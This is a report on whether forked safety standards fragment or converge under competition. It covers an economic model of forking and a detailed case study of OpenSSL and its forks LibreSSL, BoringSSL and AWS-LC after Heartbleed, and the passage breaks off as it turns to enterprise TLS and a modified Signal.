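# Whether forkable safety standards fragment or converge under competitive pressure

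## What forking is, and when rival versions split or come back together

A fork is a copy of something, usually a computer program, that its new owners develop separately from the original. The name comes from Unix operating systems, where the fork system call duplicates a running process. Programmers borrowed it for projects that start from the same source code and then diverge. Open-source licences deliberately let anyone take the code, change it and publish the result, even in competition with the people who wrote it.

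Many safety and security protections now reach the public through material of this kind. Open-source libraries encrypt web traffic, phone makers build on an operating system that anyone may copy, and developers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user) borrow each other's code and rules. Competition might make the copies diverge, or lead suppliers to drop protections that cost them money. It might also do neither, because a version that nobody else uses is often worth little.

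Suppose a parents' association writes a checklist for packed lunches on school trips. It bans nuts and requires that every ingredient be on the label and that a second adult read the label before any child eats. Other schools copy it. A school that rewrites its copy and maintains it alone has made a fork. The association's list is the upstream, the original that the fork came from and may keep taking changes from. The committee that decides what goes into the official list is the steward. Capture means that one party or a narrow group controls the standard and bends it to its own interest, as would happen if a catering firm gained control of the committee and made its own branded labels compulsory. A weaker variant is a version that drops or loosens a protection the original required, such as a list that leaves out the second adult because adults are scarce on trips.

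After some years the district may have nine lists, so that caterers pack differently for every school and parents cannot tell what "allergy-safe" means. This is an example of fragmentation, in which rival versions persist but do not work together or do not guarantee the same protection. In convergence, rival versions return to one shared text, or lead to the same behaviour in practice even where the texts still differ.

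The same trip illustrates the remaining terms. A derivative is either a fork or an imitation, such as the list a school writes after reading the association's, without copying a sentence. A caterer gets a compatibility benefit when many schools use the same list. The district might publish a conformance test, a set of checks that a kitchen must pass before it may claim to follow the list. A gatekeeper is a party whose refusal shuts a version out, such as a museum that turns away groups whose kitchens have not passed. The safety default is the protection a system applies when its user changes no setting, like the lunch a child gets when the parents return no form.

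Writers disagree about what counts as a fork. *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) describes an older, narrow use, in which a community splits into camps with incompatible versions, and a newer, broader use that covers any separate project built from existing code. The broader sense applies here because the narrow one would exclude forks that stay compatible, which are some of the most interesting.

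### Code, specifications and policies

Three kinds of things can be forked, and code is the simplest. The licence grants the right to fork it, the fork runs as soon as someone makes it, and anyone can test whether it still works with the original.

A specification is a document that tells implementers how their products must behave to work together. Specifications often don't come with the right to fork them. The *Document license* (2023) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, lets people copy its documents and change the code examples in them, but expressly prohibits publishing a modified version for use as a technical specification. W3C's *Intellectual rights* explains that the ban is meant to avoid interoperability problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, makes the same distinction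 between code and text. According to the IETF Trust (2022), which holds the IETF's intellectual property, the code in IETF standards is open source but the text is not, largely because the IETF wanted to keep control over changes.

These bans may not achieve much. W3C's *FAQ Supplement Regarding License for HTML 5 Specifications* (2010) lists several organisations that had already made derivative specifications or profiles without permission, including ISO, the international standards body, and the Consumer Electronics Association. Robin Berjon, a long-time participant in web standards, knew of multiple attempts over a decade to fork W3C specifications, and wrote that the licence had not helped in any of them (Berjon, in *W3C Specifications Should Use an Open License*). Patents may discourage forking more. W3C's members promise not to charge for patents needed to implement a W3C standard,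 but W3C notes that this promise covers only implementations of the official text, so anyone who implements a fork loses that protection.

Written policies and working practices are held together even more loosely, because they don't have to run or connect to anything. A company can restate another company's commitments in its own words without asking anyone, and leave out the awkward ones. Differences between two policies never produce an error message, so most of what keeps versions of code compatible is missing, and a reader has to compare the texts line by line to notice that they have diverged.

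### Compatibility and protection are separate questions

People who worry about forks tend to confuse two questions: whether the versions still work with each other, and whether each version's users are as well protected as before. The answers can differ. A fork may exchange messages perfectly with the original but skip a check that the original performs, which leaves its users less protected. Another fork may refuse an old, weak form of encryption that the original still accepts, which protects its users better but makes it incompatible with some older products.

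Protection can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,820 actively maintained forks of popular projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Upstream maintainers accept about 90% of the contributions that forks submit, but the median fork submits only about 7% of its changes. Forks are also slow to take changes from upstream. The study tracked 33,767 individual changes from when they were first written until the last fork to adopt them had done so, and 72.9% of that time was spent waiting for forks to pull them in. The researchers then checked by hand 153 cases in which one repository had a security-related change that a related one lacked, and confirmed 83 as potential known but unpatched flaws. A filter built to find such gaps selected the 153 cases, so the result does not imply that half of all forks are exposed. The researchers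 also wrote 35 working demonstrations of attacks, which shows that some of these gaps could be exploited.

One case in the same paper shows how this affects users. In 2025 a flaw came to light in a family of libraries that unpack archive files. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, had lost its maintainers without any announcement and was not going to get a patch. Another fork had a patch, but users had to find out about it and switch to it.

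*Did You Forkget It?* (2025) attributes the problem to staffing. Anyone can copy a repository with one click, but small projects don't have the people to keep the copy up to date. Still, a missing patch doesn't always make a fork vulnerable. The maintainer of a Linux fork for Sony's Xperia phones, which use ARM chips, pointed out to the researchers that flaws specific to x86 processors do no harm there, even though the fork contains the faulty code.

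### A model of two firms and two technologies

Economists have a usable theory of compatibility, at least. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, ask why markets that ought to settle on one standard so often fail to. Their model has two firms, each with a technology it prefers. A firm receives a private benefit b if it uses its own technology. This benefit may come from patents, past research spending, or a head start in building products. A firm also receives c if both firms adopt the same technology, whichever it is. Usually c is positive, since customers value products that work together, but for some firms it is negative, because compatibility would let rivals in.

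With b = 1 and c = 4 for both firms, the payoffs are as follows, firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 keeps its own technology | Firm 2 switches to firm 1's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps its own technology | 1, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Firm 1 switches to firm 2's | 4, 5 | 0, 0 |

Simcoe and Watson use "fork" more narrowly than this report does, only for a version that breaks backward compatibility. They also use "fragmentation" for one cause of incompatibility, a failed attempt to agree, while the definition above covers lasting incompatibility whatever its cause.

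Forking in their sense arises when the firms disagree about compatibility itself, with one having a positive c and the other a negative c. If each firm's b is larger than the size of its c, both use their own technology whatever the other does, so the fork is stable. It may even be efficient, because the variety can be worth more than the compatibility the firms give up.

If c outweighs b, the fork is contested. One firm keeps trying to match the other, which keeps trying to get away, so no settled pair of choices satisfies both. Simcoe and Watson call this the game of "pesky little brother". Their example is AOL's instant messenger in the late 1990s. AOL had the most users, and rivals wrote software to connect to its network. AOL blocked them, though the connection worked at times. A contest like this ends only when the payoffs change. In AOL's case, a US regulator approved its merger with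 Time Warner in 2001 with a condition about opening its user directory, and cross-network deals followed over the next few years. By then, newer ways of messaging were also making the quarrel irrelevant.

Fragmentation is the more surprising case, because here both firms want a common standard. Each has c greater than b, and they disagree only about whose technology it should be. Two of the possible equilibria are the sensible ones in which somebody gives way. In the remaining equilibrium neither firm knows whether the other will yield, and each picks at random with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let p be the chance that the other firm keeps its own technology. Keeping your own then earns b + (1 − p)c, and switching earns pc. The two are equal when

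p = (b + c) / 2c.

With b = 1 and c = 4, each firm keeps its own technology with probability 0.625. They end up on the same technology only if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability 2 × 0.625 × 0.375, or about 47%. About 39% of the time, both keep their own. In the remaining 14% of cases, both switch, so they still use different technologies and get nothing. Each firm's expected payoff is (b + c)/2, or 2.5, which is less than the 4 that even the firm giving way would have received from an agreement.

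If b rises to 3 and c stays the same, each firm keeps its own technology with probability 0.875, and they coordinate about 22% of the time. The expected payoff is 3.5, and the firm that gives way would still get 4. So as private stakes grow, agreement becomes rarer and the firms have less to gain from it.

These percentages come from one of three equilibria, and Simcoe and Watson expect sophisticated firms to avoid it by talking to each other when b is small, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The general pattern does carry over to real cases. A standard that would leave everyone better off can still fail, and it fails more often the more each side has already invested in its own version.

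Their modem case fits well. In early 1997 two incompatible kinds of 56K modem, X2 and Flex, reached the market together. By October just over half of internet providers had upgraded, but none of the largest had, and neither type led. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, announced agreement on a compromise standard in February 1998 and approved it that September, after which sales were strong. US Robotics, the company behind X2, had good reason to accept the compromise because it included a substantial amount of the company's intellectual property. In the model's terms, US Robotics could keep part of its b without having to win.

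Splintering needs more players. If the compatibility benefit arrives only when everyone adopts the same technology, a firm that switches alone loses b and gains nothing. All the firms therefore stay put, even though none of them is fighting over which technology becomes the standard. American railways in the 1860s ran on at least 23 different track gauges, mostly because of separate local decisions. By the 1880s two were left. The southern companies converted about 13,000 miles of track to match the North during May and June 1886, which was possible because a cartel could assure each railway that its neighbours would switch too.

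### How versions come back together

The modem makers and the railways reached compatibility by different routes. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the four main ones. Firms can fight in the market until one technology wins, which strands the loser's customers and makes cautious buyers wait. They can negotiate in a standards committee. They can follow a dominant firm or a very large customer, which is roughly how Google's contracts with Android phone makers worked. Or they can leave the versions incompatible and build converters between them. Industries often switch routes partway, as happened with modems and with HTML, the language of web pages, which two rival groups oversaw for years.

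In the best historical count, few software forks had rejoined the original. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) used a 2011 search of the English Wikipedia to identify 220 forks with a new name, separate infrastructure and a separate group of developers. Only seven (3.2%) had merged back into the original, and a merger often meant that developers dropped one of the two code bases rather than combining them. Both versions were still under development in 43.6% of cases. Only the original had ended in 29.8%, only the fork in 13.8%, and both in 8.7%.

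That is weaker evidence for lasting splits than it looks. The sample excludes compatible offshoots by definition and favours forks dramatic enough to appear in an encyclopedia. The figure for originals that ended is high mostly because 44 of those 65 forks were started to rescue a project that was dying or might die. More importantly, the count covers only code and organisations. Two programs developed separately for twenty years can still read the same files and follow the same protocol, and a safety standard may need only that kind of convergence.

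### When a weaker variant pays

The model explains whether versions match. It has no term for how safe they are, and two firms could coordinate perfectly on a bad standard. A simple rule can fill the gap. It is this reference's own illustration and rests on no published model. A supplier profits from dropping a protection when

k > c + v × d.

Here k is what the supplier saves by dropping the protection, and c is the compatibility benefit it loses by doing so. The chance that buyers notice is v, and d is the value of the sales the supplier loses if they do.

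If k = 10, c = 6, v = 0.1 and d = 50, the right-hand side is 6 + 5 = 11, so the supplier would expect to lose slightly more than it saves by dropping the protection. With no compatibility benefit at stake (c = 0), it would save 10 and expect to lose 5, so it drops the protection. If c is still zero but buyers notice three times in ten, the expected loss rises to 15 and the supplier keeps the protection. When c is zero, the turning point in this example is v = 0.2.

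In this rule, c includes only the compatibility that depends on the protection. If a product can skip a security check and still work with everyone else's products, the supplier loses no compatibility by skipping it, and c is zero no matter how much the market values compatibility. A conformance test that includes the check can raise c if a gatekeeper requires products to pass. An app store that rejects products without the protection, for example, in effect makes the compatibility benefit depend on it.

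Much the same is true of v. Buyers can often see whether a product works but seldom whether it is safe, so v may be tiny unless someone inspects and reports. The report must also be meaningful to buyers, which is harder to achieve where producers can choose among certifiers, as timber companies can.

Some buyers dislike a protection because it slows them down, in which case d is negative and dropping the protection wins sales. The rule leaves out any harm to people who aren't buyers. It also doesn't explain the unpatched forks that Zhu and colleagues found, since in most of those cases probably nobody made such a calculation.

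### The right to leave, and the case for one stable text

So far forking has appeared mainly as a risk that other forces limit, but an older argument treats it as a check on the steward. The lawyer Luis Villa made this argument to W3C members in *Forking and Standards* (2013), during a dispute over whether people outside W3C should be free to modify the HTML specification. He argued that the people who write a standard come from different organisations and have to trust each other. If they can take the text and carry on elsewhere, no single organisation can ruin the work for everyone. A steward who grants that right makes a credible promise to behave, because the members can leave if it doesn't. Villa was thinking of W3C's handling of HTML from 1999 to 2006. Most participants in the HTML group believed that W3C had stalled the language in those years, and they voted for a licence that allowed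 forks, although many of them were implementers with the most to gain from a fixed text.

Scott Peterson, of the software company Red Hat's legal team, argues in *Governance without rules* (2019) that the mere possibility of a fork lets some open-source projects do well under a single all-powerful leader. Standards bodies usually lack this check because a group that leaves can rarely take the organisation's credibility with it, so they need elaborate procedural rules to stay fair. Nyman and Lindman recount that when developers came to distrust the companies that owned MySQL and OpenOffice, they continued the code as MariaDB and LibreOffice. A fork like these can copy the code, but it doesn't automatically get the trademarks, reputation or existing users.

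The usual objection to forking is that implementers need one stable text. W3C argued in 2010 that while several versions compete, costs and confusion rise, web authors have to learn more than one version, and there is no longer the stable reference point that makes a standard valuable. The web standards editor Anne van Kesteren (2012) posted a W3C reply that reported wide support for forking during early development, but also a belief that a finished industry standard would lose some "status" if people could fork it.

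Firms can fail to agree even when agreement is worth far more to both of them than going separate ways. In the example with b = 1 and c = 4, they fail more than half the time in the uncertain equilibrium. This makes the answer from David Baron, then Mozilla's representative at W3C, too quick. He argued that nobody will change a common agreement if it is worth more than changing it, and that if it isn't, the agreement probably wasn't worth having (Baron (2013)). Villa's own answer is more modest and harder to dismiss. The engineers distrusted W3C so much that the alternative to a forkable specification might have been no W3C specification at all. Berjon adds that forks take a lot of effort and that each further fork is worth less than the one before, so most disputes should end with a threat to fork rather than an actual fork, and the threat also shows the steward where the standard is failing.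 He concedes that the experiment burdens some people, such as users of accessibility tools that are slow and expensive to update.

Villa and his critics are partly arguing about the size of c, the compatibility benefit. When it is large, members lose a lot by leaving, which protects the common text but makes their threats to leave less believable. When it is small, members can leave freely, so the steward has good reason to listen to them, but implementers are less sure that there will still be a single text next year.

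Safety standards raise a problem that barely arose with HTML. The people able to fork a standard are mostly those who implement it, and they bear the burden of protections that often benefit someone else. On the school trip, the caterers and the overstretched teachers can abandon the association's checklist, but the child with the allergy cannot. A committee afraid of losing the caterers and teachers might drop the second adult from the official list, and then the right to fork would have weakened the upstream text before anyone forked it.

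## OpenSSL and its forks after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that other programs use to communicate privately. Its best-known part implements TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web addresses. Under TLS, a browser checks that it has reached the right server, the two agree on secret keys, and they encrypt everything they send each other afterwards. OpenSSL usually comes inside web servers, mail programs and operating systems, so a single mistake in it can expose a large part of the internet.

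On 7 April 2014 the project announced and patched such a mistake, known as Heartbleed. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" message, which one side sends to check that the connection is still alive. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver returns the same data. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64,000, and get back that byte plus almost 64,000 bytes of adjacent server memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) reports that up to 66% of websites were vulnerable.

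The Heartbleed bug was a missing bounds check, a common mistake in C code. It was more embarrassing that so few people had been maintaining the code. OpenSSL had long been short of money and contributors, according to Brodkin's *OpenSSL code beyond repair, claims creator of “LibreSSL” fork*, even though some of the world's richest companies used it.

### Why OpenBSD forked instead of repairing

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers put security ahead of most other things. Within weeks of Heartbleed, some of them had copied OpenSSL and begun deleting large parts of it. They called the result LibreSSL. OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, said when asked why he didn't help improve OpenSSL that the existing code was too much of a mess.

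Bob Beck, another of the developers, gave a more specific reason in a talk about the first thirty days of the work. According to *LibreSSL at BSDCan*, a set of notes on that talk, the last straw was OpenSSL's handling of memory, not Heartbleed. A C program normally requests memory from the operating system and returns it after use. With OpenBSD's memory functions, a program that uses memory it has already returned tends to crash, by design, which shows developers where the bug is. OpenSSL added its own layer, which kept returned blocks and reused the most recent one first, so a program that wrongly used a returned block could find the old contents intact and keep running. Tools designed to catch such bugs missed them. Somebody had reported the problem to OpenSSL four years earlier, and the report was still open. Outsiders can repair a project only if its steward accepts their patches, and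 OpenBSD's developers had also found it difficult to get patches accepted.

Beck's team removed the memory layer, along with support for VMS (an operating system from the 1970s), 16-bit Windows and the obsolete protocol SSLv2. They also removed OpenSSL's makeshift sources of randomness, which included the time of day and even the user's private key. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, and LibreSSL relies on the operating system for the randomness this requires. It doesn't fall back on makeshift sources if the system can't provide it. The team also removed the mode that complied with FIPS, the US government's standard for encryption modules, which they considered too intrusive. That ruled out some government buyers.

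The LibreSSL team promised to keep OpenSSL's programming interface, the set of functions that other programs call, because LibreSSL was supposed to be a drop-in replacement. Programs could still call some dangerous functions, but those functions no longer did anything. The promise conflicted from the start with the team's other goal of removing functions that no outside program should use.

According to early reports, LibreSSL's developers removed half of the source tree within a week. Blessing and colleagues, who counted only working lines of C and C++, found that the developers had removed about 60,000 of 269,000 lines (22%) by the end of June. The developers also added features, including the newer cryptographic algorithms ChaCha and Poly1305.

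### Google and Amazon make their own copies

Google forked OpenSSL to save labour. The company had used OpenSSL for years with its own patches, many of which OpenSSL's maintainers couldn't accept because they had promised other users a stable interface. By June 2014 there were more than 70 patches, and Android, Chrome and other products needed different subsets. According to ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2014), the announcement by the Google engineer in charge, managing them had become too much effort. Google therefore decided to maintain its own code base, BoringSSL, and import the changes it wanted from OpenSSL.

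Google does not promise outsiders a stable interface for BoringSSL, its fork of OpenSSL. In the project's description, Google advises third parties not to depend on it and warns that doing so is "likely to be frustrating". Each Google program that uses BoringSSL ships its own copy, and when engineers change a function, they update the programs that call it. Google loses very little from being incompatible with OpenSSL and its other forks, because it controls both the library and the programs that use it.

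The split was friendly. Google said it would keep sending bug fixes to OpenSSL, and at the LibreSSL team's request it relicensed some of its earlier OpenSSL contributions so LibreSSL could use them. It also kept funding the OpenBSD Foundation and the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund the Linux Foundation set up after Heartbleed to support software the internet depends on.

Amazon later built AWS-LC from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code for its cloud services and their customers. Kehrer and Gaynor (2026), who maintain a cryptography library for Python, write in *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* that both BoringSSL and AWS-LC use formally verified code, which is mathematically proven to compute what its specification requires. They consider OpenSSL to be behind in formal verification.

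### How many flaws the forks removed

Public vulnerability counts make OpenSSL's forks look more secure than they are. For 2010 to 2020, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 153 flaws in OpenSSL, six in LibreSSL and one in BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues searched the forks' code changes, mailing lists and advisories by hand and concluded that the last two figures were far too low, because most flaws that the forks shared with OpenSSL had never been listed under the forks' names.

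For a better comparison, they then took the 59 flaws that were already in OpenSSL when the forks began but came to light only after 11 July 2014, the day of LibreSSL's first release. For each flaw, they checked whether the faulty code was still in LibreSSL and BoringSSL on that day. The forks' own records omitted about a third of the flaws, so for those the researchers compared the source files directly.

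| | OpenSSL | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the code removed by July 2014 | – | 22% | 70% |
| Inherited flaws still present, of 59 | 59 | 44 | 35 |
| Flaws listed in the national database, 2010–2020 | 153 | 6 | 1 |
| Average complexity of the code | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

LibreSSL's developers removed 15 flaws and Google's engineers removed 24, in both cases mostly by deleting code they didn't want anyway. This is good evidence that deleting code removes flaws, because the researchers could see that the faulty lines were gone. They also describe a linear relationship between code removed and flaws removed. That is harder to accept, because it rests on two forks, and Google removed 70% of the code but only 41% of the flaws. By the paper's line counts, the code that remained in Google's fork, BoringSSL, had about 0.4 of these flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.2 in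 OpenSSL. Perhaps the old ciphers that Google discarded were less dangerous, line for line, than the core that every TLS library needs, or researchers had examined those ciphers less. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), the later version of the study, found over a third of vulnerabilities in the code that implements TLS and its predecessors, which a fork cannot simply delete.

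The comparison also covers only one point in time, gives every flaw the same weight, and leaves out flaws that the forks' developers introduced themselves. Packt's *Comparing OpenSSL with LibreSSL* mentions one in LibreSSL, CVE-2017-8301, which OpenSSL did not have and which could lead a program to accept an invalid certificate. The forks also grew, and by 2020 LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been at the time of Heartbleed. Meanwhile OpenSSL's developers had tidied up their own code, which had scored 6.9 in 2014 on the table's complexity measure, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code.

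So the forks probably started out safer than the OpenSSL of July 2014, BoringSSL by a wider margin. These figures have little bearing on whether the forks were still safer five years later.

### One protocol, several programming interfaces

The forks did not divide TLS, because the IETF publishes the protocol and a library that departed from it would have trouble connecting to the rest of the web. When a connection starts, the browser or other client lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and the server picks from the list. LibreSSL could therefore drop SSLv2 and still connect to anything that supported a newer version. Similarly, a phone that runs BoringSSL can open a page on a server that runs OpenSSL. By contrast, the variant of TLS 1.3 that the European standards body ETSI published changed the protocol and gave up one of its protections.

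Having several implementations of one protocol may even be a safeguard, since a bug in one library then can't affect every server. This argument came up in December 2020, when Gentoo Linux developers were debating whether to drop LibreSSL. Górny (2020), in *Discontinuing LibreSSL support?*, complained that nobody had offered a reason why LibreSSL would be better for anyone. Peter Stuge answered that a monoculture is harmful in itself.

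Stuge had a point, but a young fork adds little diversity. On the day of its release, LibreSSL contained three quarters of OpenSSL's hidden flaws. Helmert (2020), in *Discontinuing LibreSSL support?*, noted in the same debate that a newly disclosed vulnerability affected both libraries, more than six years after the fork. A library written from scratch, such as GnuTLS, offers more protection against shared bugs. As a fork's code diverges, it becomes more independent but also harder to support alongside the original.

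The programming interface matters here because a web server's developers write their code around the names, arguments and data structures of a particular library's functions. As hkario, the main developer of a TLS test suite, explained in *LibreSSL languishes on Linux* (2021), the TLS libraries have to work with each other across a network but don't share an interface. This made it awkward for hkario to run one set of tests against all of them. Two programs can communicate perfectly over a network even if neither would compile with the other's library.

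### Why Linux and Python went back to OpenSSL

LibreSSL started with nearly the same interface as OpenSSL 1.0.1, but OpenSSL's developers then changed theirs, most of all in version 1.1.0 (2016). Maintainers of programs that used the library could keep calling the old functions, which worked with LibreSSL but would eventually disappear from OpenSSL, or move to the new ones, which LibreSSL often lacked. *LibreSSL languishes on Linux* (ametlwn, 2021) describes a third option, which was to support and test both interfaces and accept more complicated code.

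LibreSSL's developers could have copied each new function promptly, and sometimes did. Ted Unangst, one of them, admitted in *libressl* that the promise of compatibility had been "hit and miss". He joked about retroactively clarifying it to mean only that people could still write programs that worked with both libraries. LibreSSL was in much the same position as the little brother in Simcoe and Watson's model, always trying to match someone who moves. But OpenSSL's developers were redesigning their own library, not trying to avoid being matched, and other people's programs followed it because it had the most users.

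Some organisations could take on this extra work. OpenBSD made LibreSSL its default, and its volunteers patched third-party software to work with it. By 2015, OpenBSD's *Some More LibreSSL/OpenSSL comparisons* credited them with more than 9,000 ports, OpenBSD's term for adapted packages. Apple ships LibreSSL with macOS, and Microsoft uses it in the remote-login software that comes with Windows. In each case, the same organisation chooses the library and adapts the software it ships to use that library.

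Linux distributions package thousands of programs written by outside developers, most of whom test only with OpenSSL. Alpine Linux used LibreSSL as its main TLS library for a while but returned to OpenSSL in January 2019, according to an article that Dale (2021) shared with OpenSSL's developers in *LibreSSL*. Most other distributions had never switched.

Gentoo stopped supporting LibreSSL in February 2021. The official notice, *LibreSSL support discontinued* (Górny, 2021), explains what went wrong. At first the trouble came from programs that called old, insecure OpenSSL functions that LibreSSL had removed. Later, most of the trouble arose because LibreSSL lacked newer functions but reported itself as compatible with OpenSSL versions that had them. The makers of Qt, a toolkit for graphical programs, refused to support LibreSSL, so Gentoo had to maintain its own patches to make Qt work with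 it. Some faults got through and broke working systems. Security fixes for other programs often arrived late because somebody had to adapt them to LibreSSL first.

Such delays can offset the benefit of forking a project to make it safer. Gentoo's users had a library with fewer inherited flaws, but they waited longer for fixes to everything that depended on it, and some of them may have been less secure than people who ran plain OpenSSL. The 2026 study of GitHub forks by Zhu and colleagues found that security fixes were slow to reach the forks themselves, but on Gentoo the delay extended to programs that nobody had forked.

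Python followed the same year. *Drop support for OpenSSL 1.0.2 in 3.10* explains that its developers already had to maintain extra code for OpenSSL's older interface and test against three OpenSSL versions. Heimes (2020), in *PEP 644*, proposed that Python's standard library support only OpenSSL 1.1.1 or later and drop "incompatible forks". The Python Steering Council's *PEP 644 Accepted* gives easier maintenance as a reason and adds that almost all platforms already had OpenSSL 1.1.1 by default. Python 3.10 came out without LibreSSL support in October 2021, and ramikg (2021), in *Remove LibreSSL support*, immediately proposed deleting the remaining workarounds.

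LibreSSL's team was too small to keep up with this. Packt counts about 1,500 patches from 36 developers between the end of 2018 and the beginning of 2021. OpenSSL merged more than 5,000 from 276 developers in the same period, some of whom worked at Oracle, Red Hat and IBM. LibreSSL's developers were more productive, averaging about 42 patches each against 18 for OpenSSL's, but that doesn't help a program that needs a function LibreSSL lacks.

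### What the forks did for OpenSSL

In Gentoo's notice, Górny also argued for going back because OpenSSL had improved so much since 2014 that the original reasons for the fork no longer applied. Kehrer and Gaynor, otherwise severe critics of OpenSSL, agree that it improved in the years just after Heartbleed. The project introduced real code review, ran automatic tests on changes, and adopted fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. A case study by James Walden, which Blessing and colleagues summarise, likewise found that OpenSSL's developers adopted more of the recommended practices and made the code less complex.

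Heartbleed caused both the forks and OpenSSL's reforms, so the reforms don't prove that competition disciplines a steward. The money is easiest to trace. Large companies paid into the Core Infrastructure Initiative because of the bug, and in May 2014 a blogger who admired LibreSSL was already worried that the fund would go to OpenSSL instead (*OpenSSL is dead, long live LibreSSL* (2014)). The OpenBSD Foundation had asked the Linux Foundation for support but had received no commitment by the time of Beck's talk. The forks didn't bring in the new money, and at first they competed with OpenSSL for it.

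The forks' influence on OpenSSL's code is more plausible but hard to isolate. Google offered bug fixes, and BoringSSL showed that a library could perform the same core TLS functions with about a third of the code. OpenSSL's developers were slow to follow. LibreSSL dropped SSLv2 in 2014. OpenSSL's developers turned off its successor, SSLv3, by default in 2016. Help Net Security's *OpenSSL 4.0.0 release cuts deprecated protocols and gains post-quantum support* reports that they deleted the SSLv3 code in 2026, together with the last remnant of SSLv2. OpenSSL serves far more kinds of users than its forks do, and someone usually still depends on the old parts.

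If nobody had forked OpenSSL after Heartbleed, most of the early reforms would probably have come anyway, since the bug itself brought the money and the scrutiny. The forks' more lasting contribution may be that they gave large users an alternative to reshaping OpenSSL. Google, which carried 70 patches and needed its own release schedule, might otherwise have tried to do that, but it could build what it wanted in its own fork. No single company controls OpenSSL today. A foundation and a corporation run the project, share the work and pay engineers, and the foundation held elections to its advisory committee in September 2026. These arrangements took shape long after 2014, so it would be hard to credit LibreSSL with them.

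### New complaints, and a move back towards the forks

By 2021 OpenSSL looked like the settled choice. cortana (2021), in *LibreSSL languishes on Linux*, quoted a group of cryptographers who recommended OpenSSL and described 2010 to 2016 as a "dark period" that had passed. After OpenSSL 3.0 came out that September, opinion began to change in some of the projects that depended on it.

Kehrer and Gaynor published their complaints about OpenSSL in January 2026, after twelve years of building on it. Version 3 let outside suppliers plug in their own implementations of an algorithm, and a program could swap them at any point while running. Supporting this required extra checks and memory work in nearly every operation. Loading a certain kind of public key became five to eight times slower than in version 1.1.1, and was still three times slower after later improvements. The interface also became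 wordier. One step of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers, takes 37 lines of code with OpenSSL and 19 with BoringSSL.

Kehrer and Gaynor's account of OpenSSL's testing is more worrying for security. Version 3.0.4 contained a critical memory error that affected certain processors. OpenSSL's automatic tests caught it only when they ran on one of those processors, and the developers apparently took the occasional failures for noise. Kehrer and Gaynor also reject the usual explanation that the project lacks money. OpenSSL's two organisations employ more engineers than work full time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL. That makes the comparison of 276 developers with 36 look less flattering to OpenSSL than it did in 2021.

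hkario (2026), in *Awesome article, some return from the field*, objected that version 3.5 was only slightly slower than 1.1.1. The two sides may be measuring different things, since loading a key is only one part of what a server does. But wtarreau (2026), the main author of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, reported in *This was inevitably going to happen* that OpenSSL's memory operations often dominated processor time in live use. His project had published similar complaints.

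Kehrer and Gaynor decided to stop requiring every new feature to work with OpenSSL. They plan to offer ML-KEM and a related signature method only to users of LibreSSL, BoringSSL or AWS-LC. They are also looking into shipping one of the forks in their prebuilt packages, and if that works they will consider dropping OpenSSL. Five years earlier, Python's core developers had dropped support for the forks to save themselves work.

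Both decisions make sense if projects weigh the effort of moving against the effort of staying. In 2021 a project could avoid work by following OpenSSL alone. Now OpenSSL's changes make work for the projects that stay. OpenSSL (2026) released version 4.0 in April, and programs written for older versions need changes to run with it. Version 4.0 removed, among other things, the plug-in interface that dated from 2000, although OpenSSL (2025) will support version 3.5, which still has it, until April 2030. Version 4.1 followed in the autumn, and OpenSSL now plans a major release every two years, with 5.0 due in October 2027. Developers who have to rewrite their program's calls to the library anyway can consider writing them for a different one.

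BoringSSL is an odd choice for projects trying to avoid a changing interface, since Google promises even less stability than OpenSSL does. It suits projects like Kehrer and Gaynor's, which can ship a fixed copy of the library, but they must then release a new package themselves whenever that copy needs a security fix. Such fixes are still routine. In September 2026, OpenSSL's developers patched a high-severity flaw in DTLS, the version of TLS for connections that tolerate lost data. According to Lojo (2026), in *OpenSSL Fixes DTLS Memory Leak*, the flaw could leak fragments of a program's memory, as Heartbleed had.

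Kehrer and Gaynor told users who dislike the plan to engage with OpenSSL and help improve it. This is the threat to leave that Villa described in the dispute over HTML, and it is credible because three maintained forks already exist. In *Awesome article, some return from the field*, Tarnyko (2026), an OpenSSL user who could live with the slower speed, was more worried that projects would diverge and fragment the ecosystem. Fragmentation would mainly burden Linux distributions, which might have to package and patch three or four TLS libraries instead of one. Web users would probably not notice, because the libraries would still connect to each other.

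## Two forks that gave up a protection: enterprise TLS and a modified Signal

OpenSSL's forks changed the software but not the TLS protocol. In October 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant of the protocol to let companies decrypt traffic on their own networks. TeleMessage, an Israeli company, modified the messaging app Signal for customers who had to archive their staff's messages. Both variants removed a protection but still worked with the original, so the person at the other end usually wouldn't notice.

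### Forward secrecy

Older versions of TLS let a server use one long-term key to set up every connection. The browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it, and the server decrypted it with its private key. With this method, called RSA key exchange, someone can record encrypted traffic now, steal the private key years later and read all of it. *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged* (Preuß Mattsson, 2023) mentions reports of mass surveillance that relied on stolen keys in this way.

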